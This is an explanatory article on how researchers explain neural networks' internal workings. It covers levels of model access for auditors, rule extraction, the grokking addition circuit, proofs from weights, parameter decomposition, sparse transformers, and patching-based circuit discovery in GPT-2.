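# Explaining how a model works inside: from full access to its parameters to shadow models that imitate it

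## What it means to explain a model's internal workings, and how much access that takes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an X-ray, into an output, such as the next word or a diagnosis, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the rules the network ends up following. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without recording what each number does. Explaining a network's internal workings means describing, in terms a person can follow, how it gets from input to output.

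Researchers who try to explain a model's internal workings have very different amounts of access to it. Some have all of the network's parameters and try to derive or prove what it does. Others record what happens inside the network as it runs, or change something there and observe the effect. Others see only its outputs, so they train a simpler "shadow model" to imitate them and study that instead. In all this work, "internal dynamics" means the computation a trained network performs on an input, not how its parameters changed during training.

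### Parameters, activations and the parts of a transformer

Training sets a network's parameters, also called weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the internal numbers the network computes for each input. Anyone who has the parameters can compute the activations for any input, but activations recorded on a thousand inputs generally don't determine the parameters or what the network would do on a new input.

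Most research on internal mechanisms is now about the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Schneider (2024) points out in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* that two vectors can be more or less alike, whereas two raw tokens are either the same or different.

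The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block, and each of these adds its output to a running vector that the network keeps for every token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, where hₖ is the residual stream after layer k:

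h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

(They leave out a step that rescales the vectors.) The final vector is the original token vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLP blocks in all the layers have added, so a researcher can split it into contributions and look for the large ones. But the contributions are not independent, because what layer 20 adds depends on what layers 1 to 19 added.

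An attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information between positions. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices of parameters to get a query, a key and a value for every position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at the others:

A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query vector, and softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the stream. The four matrices are parameters, while the queries, keys, values and weights in A are activations.

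An MLP block works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are parameters and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In the original design, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number σ outputs is the activation of one neuron. Roughly, attention heads move information between positions, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the system uses to pick the next token.

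All of this is the same for every transformer, so it doesn't explain what any particular network does. Reading the neurons one at a time doesn't help much either. Barez and colleagues note that a single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person.

### Levels of access

Software testers have long used the terms "black-box" and "white-box" testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers built and deployed a system. The table below shows which explanations each level of access makes possible. A gradient, in the third row, measures how much an output would change if a number in the input or the network changed slightly.

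| What the investigator has | Usual label | Explanations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | Black-box | Shadow models; tests of which parts of an input matter, made by altering them; the model's own written reasons |
| Output probabilities or logits | Grey-box | The same, with graded scores in place of bare answers |
| Activations and gradients | Grey-box or white-box | Maps of the inputs an output is sensitive to; tests of what information the activations carry; experiments that replace activations and measure the effect |
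| All parameters | White-box | All of the above, plus derivations and proofs from the weights |
| Training data and documentation | Outside-the-box | Tracing a behaviour to the examples that may have produced it |

Researchers define white-box and grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on new data) as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and reserve "white-box" for evaluators who can also choose what the training optimises. A reader therefore can't learn much about what an investigator could do from the label "grey-box access" alone. Causal experiments require changing the activations, so being able to look at them is not enough. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box"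 access, which gives outsiders nearly all the benefits of white-box access by letting them run any analysis they want through an interface without being able to copy the model.

Tracing a behaviour to a network's training data is somewhat different from explaining the network's internal workings. It shows which documents taught the network the behaviour, but not the computation that now produces it. Barez and colleagues include such methods in their survey mainly because researchers increasingly combine the two approaches, using internal analysis to guess where a behaviour came from and the training data to check the guess.

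Outsiders who evaluate the most advanced commercial models usually get the access described in the first row of the table. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, these evaluators could often only query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The chain of thought is itself an output and may not match the underlying computation. Evaluators typically had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose interpreting its three standards,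 "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, as black-, grey- and white-box access respectively, which suggests that white-box access is far from normal.

Companies have reasons to limit access to their models. Even with only output probabilities, an evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. With activations and gradients, they may be able to recover some of the parameters. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, on-site work and contracts could deal with most of the risk, though they would take some staff time. Until companies adopt such arrangements, outsiders who want more than a black-box explanation have to work mostly on models whose parameters are public.

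### The same division in 1995

Researchers were trying to turn trained networks into lists of if-then rules long before transformers. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Research surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived once deep learning had made opaque networks common.

Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle gave the field its standard classification in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). One of its dimensions was "translucency", or how much a method uses the network's internal workings. Diederich restates the categories in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008).

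Decompositional methods use each unit's weights and threshold to find rules for that unit, then combine these into rules for the whole network. For example, a unit might have three yes-or-no inputs, weights of 3, 2 and 2, and a threshold of 3.5. No input reaches the threshold alone, but any two together exceed it, so the unit is on exactly when at least two of the three conditions hold. This rule describes the unit completely and correctly. But finding such rules means searching through combinations of inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations and thirty have over a billion, so practical methods use shortcuts. They also assume that hidden units are close to fully on or fully off, which training does not guarantee.

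Pedagogical methods treat the network as a single black box and learn rules that map its inputs to its outputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the approach to Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, who in 1994 proposed "viewing rule extraction as a learning task" in which the function to be learned is the network's own. Shadow models are the same idea under a newer name. The approach needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. A third category, "eclectic", covers methods that combine the first two, such as those that use knowledge of the weights to help a rule-learning program.

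Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also proposed four criteria for judging the rules:

- Accuracy: the rules classify new cases correctly.
- Fidelity: the rules reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes.
- Consistency: if one trains the network again and extracts rules again, the new rules classify unseen cases the same way.
- Comprehensibility: the rules are few and short.

Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines accuracy by comparison with the truth and fidelity by comparison with the black box's own output.

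An experiment by Diederich shows that extracted rules can be hard to understand or match the original model poorly. He trained classifiers (support vector machines, not neural networks) on 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf and extracted rules pedagogically. One rule for recognising an article's topic had eleven conditions, each a limit on how often a word stem such as "oil", "jordan" or "hous" appeared. A person can read that rule but would struggle to say what it means. For a classifier of emotional tone, the extracted rules disagreed with the original on 13.3% of cases in cross-validation, while a rule set that always answered "no" would have disagreed on only about 7%. Only 8 of the 120 articles were positive cases, and the extracted rules got practically all of those wrong.

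### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

None of the four criteria from 1995 tests whether the rules describe the computation that the network actually performs. The usual word for that is now faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and set it against plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. (Usage varies, and some authors say "fidelity" when they mean faithfulness.)

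A medical example shows how faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity differ. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) describes hospital data in which pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them sooner. Suppose a network trained on such data gives a patient a low risk score because of her asthma. The explanation "The score is low because she has asthma" is faithful, but a doctor will find it absurd. "The score is low because she is young and breathing well" is plausible but false. Now suppose a shadow model predicts risk from how quickly each patient received intensive care. It might match the network almost perfectly on the hospital's records, since patients with asthma were treated quickly. It would then have high fidelity but still be unfaithful, and its predictions would differ from the network's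 when an asthmatic patient had to wait for care.

Disagreement between a shadow model and the original is strong evidence that the shadow model is not a faithful explanation, while agreement is fairly weak evidence that it is, and weaker still when the test inputs all resemble one another. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models that disagree on some input are not performing the same computation, but models that agree may still reason differently, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods. Barez and colleagues note that two networks with identical input-output behaviour may rely on radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

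Plausibility is at best weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and it does harm when people mistake it for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, they argue, this may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on reasons the model never used.

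All of these comparisons are difficult because nobody has the correct explanation of a trained network to check against. A researcher can test an image classifier on labelled pictures, but there is no such answer key for explanations. People cannot supply one by inspection either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations measures how plausible they are, not whether they are correct. Comparing explanations with the reasons a person would give has the same problem, and is most misleading when the model has made a mistake for reasons a person would not have. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is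 wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. There may also be more than one correct explanation. Camburu shows that a single prediction often has several in terms of its inputs, and for some kinds of explanation there are proofs that no unique one exists.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. They reject a yes-or-no test because an explanation simpler than the network has to leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation and the network disagree. In 2020 they left open how to measure degrees of faithfulness.

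## Explanations derived from the full set of parameters

A network's full set of parameters completely describes what it computes, but in a form that nobody can read. One way to explain the network is to rework that description mathematically until it is readable, so that the explanation follows from the parameters and not only from watching the network run. Researchers have come close to doing this in full for very small networks. Since 2025, two approaches have extended the idea to small language models, with less complete results.

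### Addition on a circle

The clearest success is the explanation of a network that adds two numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Both numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are only 12,769 possible inputs, and training used 30% of them. The network soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

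The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights works by rotation. Imagine a clock hand that moves k/113 of a full turn for each step of 1. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The remainder takes care of itself, because 113 steps make exactly k full turns and bring the hand back to where it began. Writing w for 2πk/113, the network does the following:

1. The embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
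2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, so this step is a weighted sum.
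4. The network adds up the results for several values of k and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the correct answer. In exact arithmetic, one value of k would therefore be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network uses five values, or "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

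Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits was almost exactly a sum of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. When they measured the neuron activations along the ten matching directions, the formulas in step 2 accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

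They also removed frequencies from the logits and measured the change in loss, a measure of prediction error. Removing any one key frequency made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions slightly worse. In a similar test on the neurons, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

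This is one of the best explanations of a trained network so far, though it is still an approximation. The simple formulas fit 433 of the 512 neurons well and the other 79 less well. The explanation allowed Nanda and colleagues to track the mechanism during training. By checking how much the network relied on the key frequencies at each stage, they found that the rotation method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Anyone could have measured accuracy without the explanation by running all 12,769 inputs, but testing the network on unseen pairs would have shown only the sudden improvement.

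The analysis took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

### Using an explanation to prove something

A correct explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is (99.92% on average), but this takes a lot of computation and becomes impossible for longer inputs.

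The weights show that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. A number's position in the list hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this account to write programs that prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights alone. Where the explanation leaves part of the model undescribed, the bound has to allow for the worst possible behavior from that part. A good explanation leaves little undescribed, so it should give a high bound with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, using the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity.

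Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and check only inputs with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
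| Use the whole explanation, without one technique for bounding sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem that if this type of model is right on certain simpler inputs made from a list's own numbers, it must be right on the list itself. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input, for a loss of less than five percentage points. The third strategy avoids looking at numbers three at a time by using further facts from the explanation, for example that the attention a number receives barely depends on the last number in the list.

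The size of the guarantee partly reflects how faithful the explanation is. Some of the short proofs treat the attention scores as a single simple pattern. These proofs tended to give higher guarantees for models whose scores were closer to a single pattern, even though the proofs were equally long. But the guarantee also depends on the prover's skill. In the last two rows of the table, a better technique for bounding sums doubled it. A low guarantee can therefore mean a poor explanation or a weak proof technique. A high guarantee is evidence of understanding only if the proof is short, because running the model on every input gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding.

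A proof of this kind covers every possible input, while a test on a sample can only estimate how the model does on similar inputs and can easily miss a rare failure. The proof guarantees only average accuracy, though, so a figure of 95% still leaves room for failures and doesn't show where they are. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 512 tokens, the number of possible inputs has more than 2,400 digits. Testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them, so any claim about all of them would have to come from the weights.

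Nobody has a proof like that for a language model, and Gross and colleagues ran into the main obstacle even in their tiny networks. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing each matrix with its main pattern introduces a small error, and in the real model these errors stay small when they combine. But without a known reason why they don't build up, a proof has to cover the worst combination, which in this case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee useless. Larger networks have many more such steps. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors stay small, and suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors instead of worst cases.

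### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Standard mathematical tools were enough to reveal the structure of the addition and maximum networks, but they work less well on language models. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that singular value decomposition, the usual way to break a matrix into simple patterns, handles one layer at a time, although a mechanism may span several. The method also can't separate mechanisms in "superposition", where a layer holds more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

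The paper proposed training a set of components to replace these tools, an approach now called parameter decomposition. The components must add up to the network's actual weights, as few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. In the original version every component was as large as the whole network, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many would be active at once. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by splitting each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

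W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points in the direction v and adds a proportional amount of the vector u to the output. A second network estimates how important each piece is for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. The method recovered the correct mechanisms in toy models, where the researchers knew them in advance.

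Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, apparently the largest language model decomposed in full by late 2026. Their method shrinks the unimportant pieces at random and also searches for the combination of changes that does the most damage. To show why this search matters, they imagine a separate component for every training example, each designed to produce the right output for that example alone. Used one at a time, these components would reproduce the model perfectly while explaining nothing, like a lookup table. They would fail once the others could be switched on too, because they would interfere with one another.

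The method used about 10,000 pieces for the whole model, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token position. Many had a recognisable function. For instance, one pair in the second layer detects the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens through several attention heads at once, so a researcher studying one head at a time would see only part of it. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to four times as many pieces, the number it used hardly changed. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network's own structure and not just the method's settings.

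With all its pieces, the rebuilt model was almost as good as the original (a loss of 2.72 against 2.71). With only the pieces rated important for each input, its loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The short descriptions based on those pieces therefore leave out a good deal of what the model does.

One example shows how misleading a short description can be. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces of the model that by themselves raise this probability to 0.895 and whose roles seem simple. Some carry forward the information that the princess is female, while others respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. But when a search partly restored other, supposedly irrelevant pieces in the most damaging combination, the probability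 fell below 0.0005. A circuit trained to withstand such changes needed 150 pieces, not all of which Bushnaq and colleagues tried to explain, and even then the probability could drop to 0.443.

The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so they capture something real. They are enough to produce the answer, but most of the computation behind it normally happens in other parts of the network, including whatever suppresses competing words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that looks for small circuits without a worst-case search. Their own decomposition isn't fully robust either: it withstands about 20 steps of searching but fails badly at 160. They don't know how much robustness is enough, since a sufficiently long search could exploit meaningless noise in parts that the network is barely using.

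A piece can also be edited once its function is known. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one piece so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit required no training, although conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a favourable case.

### Training networks to be easier to read

The alternative is to train a network whose weights are less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

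They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when every other neuron and channel (one entry in an internal vector) was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or "dense", model with the same overall loss.

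The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. The first MLP block produces one signal that is positive for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. Freezing everything outside the task circuits preserved performance, but deleting the circuits severely damaged it.

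Gao and colleagues used the weights of another circuit to predict a failure that a tester might otherwise have found by chance. To decide whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. This average shrinks as tokens are added, so they expected the model to mistake very long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

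Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each. They accept that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to circuits found without a worst-case search probably applies here too, although deleting the circuits showed that the models need them.

Looking at single weights gives a less selective picture. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero, found where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They accepted the rule only if it also worked on new text. They found such rules for 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6%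 in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of equal ability. They had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

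They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" between them at each attention module and MLP block. A bridge is a pair of small trained functions that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and trained these to give nearly the same output as the dense model.

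In one test, Gao and colleagues took text with an opening double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to the value it would have for a single mark. They then used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, whose probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the dense model has a matching signal at the same point, but they don't show that it computes that signal with the same few connections. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

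All of these methods depend on the network having some structure much simpler than its full list of weights. The addition network has such structure, and so do parts of small language models. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to use bridges to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, in larger models. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit any attempt at a complete explanation.

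## Testing an explanation by changing the network

Researchers have derived mechanisms from the weights only for small networks and for parts of slightly larger ones. With ordinary language models, they more often test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They can do this without first working out what the weights mean. For example, if a certain attention head determines which name the model writes next, then replacing that head's output with a different one should change the name.

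### Patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching uses two inputs that differ in some relevant detail. The researcher runs the model on a counterfactual input x′ and saves the activations, then runs it on the original input x while overwriting the activation of one component n with the saved value. If L is some measure of the output, then

effect of n = L(x, with n set to its value on x′) − L(x)

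The researcher averages the effect over many pairs of inputs. A large effect means the component carries something that differs between the two inputs and that the output depends on.

The most studied circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. To make counterfactual inputs, they replaced the names in these sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar the same but left no repeated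 name and no obvious answer.

Patching a head changes the input of every later component, so it doesn't reveal which of them used the head's output. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which replaces the head's output only where chosen later components receive it directly. The other heads keep their original values. This let them start at the output and work backwards:

1. They patched each head's direct contribution to the logits. Three heads in the later layers raised the logit difference most. These "name movers" attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
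2. They patched the paths leading into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. Four earlier heads turned out to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. They patched the paths leading into those four heads. The heads they found there detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on its position.

The circuit thus finds the repeated name, ignores it and outputs the remaining one. The finished version has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including two that make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Wang and colleagues also checked some of the roles in other ways. When they multiplied the vector for a name by a name mover's weights, the same name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But the circuit explains only how attention heads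 move information, which is part of the computation. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact throughout, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are knocked out.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists four ways to test a circuit, two for each property.

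| Input | What the researcher overwrites | Expected result | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit, with counterfactual activations | The model fails | Necessity |
| Original | Everything outside the circuit, with counterfactual activations | The model still succeeds | Sufficiency |
| Counterfactual | The circuit, with original activations | The model gives the original answer | Sufficiency |
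| Counterfactual | Everything outside the circuit, with original activations | The model still doesn't give the original answer | Necessity |

A part can do a job without being necessary for it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect this backup comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it learns to work without them. A part can also be sufficient without being the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits that succeeds if either one works. An explanation that mentions only one circuit would identify a sufficient part but leave out half of the mechanism.

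To catch such omissions, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or by type. When they searched for the most damaging choice, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. So the circuit is missing something, but this test couldn't show what, because the heads found by the search formed no meaningful group.

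Researchers usually summarise sufficiency in one number:

score = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(model) is the logit difference of the intact model, m(circuit) is the logit difference when everything outside the circuit is replaced, and m(nothing) is the logit difference when everything is replaced. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the intact model and 0 with everything replaced. If the circuit alone gives 3.4, it scores 3.4/4.0 = 0.85. If the circuit gives only 2.0 when the test is repeated with a different replacement value, the score drops to 0.5, although neither the model nor the circuit has changed. A score can also exceed 1. A circuit that gave 5.0 would score 1.25, which would be a bad sign, since it probably lacks parts of the model that normally lower the logit difference.

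Papers on circuits call this number "faithfulness", but "circuit score" is a safer name because the number is based on comparing outputs, as fidelity is. Wang and colleagues used a version without the subtraction, and their circuit scored 87%. A much smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the two opposing heads scored about as well, but it was easier to show that this circuit was incomplete.

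### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, over many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the connections between them. Working from the output back to the input, it replaces the value carried by one edge at a time with its counterfactual value and measures how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. If the replacement increases this distance by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

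In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the results depended heavily on the choice of counterfactual inputs, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm checked the edges. The researcher also chooses the threshold, which determines the size of the circuit.

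ACDC is slow because each edge needs its own run of the model. Gradients offer a shortcut. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the slope of the output measure with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying each slope by the amount the activation would have changed gives an estimate of the effect:

effect of n ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

If patching would lower an activation by 0.5, and each unit of that activation adds 2 to the logit difference, attribution patching estimates an effect of −1. The technique needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components there are.

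Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and kept the edges with the largest estimates. On two of three tasks, this recovered the circuits people had found by hand better than ACDC did. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patching, and on average they were about twice the size of the real effects. The estimates are based on a slope, which describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas patching makes a big one, and the response often flattens out along the way. The estimates were apparently good enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones, but not to measure how important each edge was.

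The heatmaps that highlight influential words or pixels rest on the same approximation. One common kind multiplies each input number by its gradient. Apart from the sign, the product estimates the effect of setting that number to zero without actually making the change, so it can be wrong for the same reason as attribution patching. Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual input, which requires extra runs.

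In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) changed the slope instead. Their "relevance patching" takes its multipliers from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older heatmap method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules. In a transformer, some of these rules treat the attention weights and the rescaling of vectors as constants, which removes much of the curvature. Attribution graphs of a model's computation use a similar simplification. They compared both shortcuts with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006), while relevance patching reached 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and researchers have to choose suitable rules for each type of network.

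### Testing what a component represents

A researcher can know that a component matters without knowing what it represents. To test a claim about what it represents, the researcher can write the explanation as a small algorithm and match each of the algorithm's variables to some of the network's activations. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, and compares the results.

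Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate this with addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so the usual algorithm carries a 1. 30 + 47 needs no carry. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. If certain activations in the network hold the carry, then copying them from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should also produce 32. The researcher repeats this for many pairs and reports how often the network and the algorithm agree. This test is more demanding than checking that the answer changes, because damage to a network can easily cause a wrong answer, but rarely the particular one that the explanation predicts.

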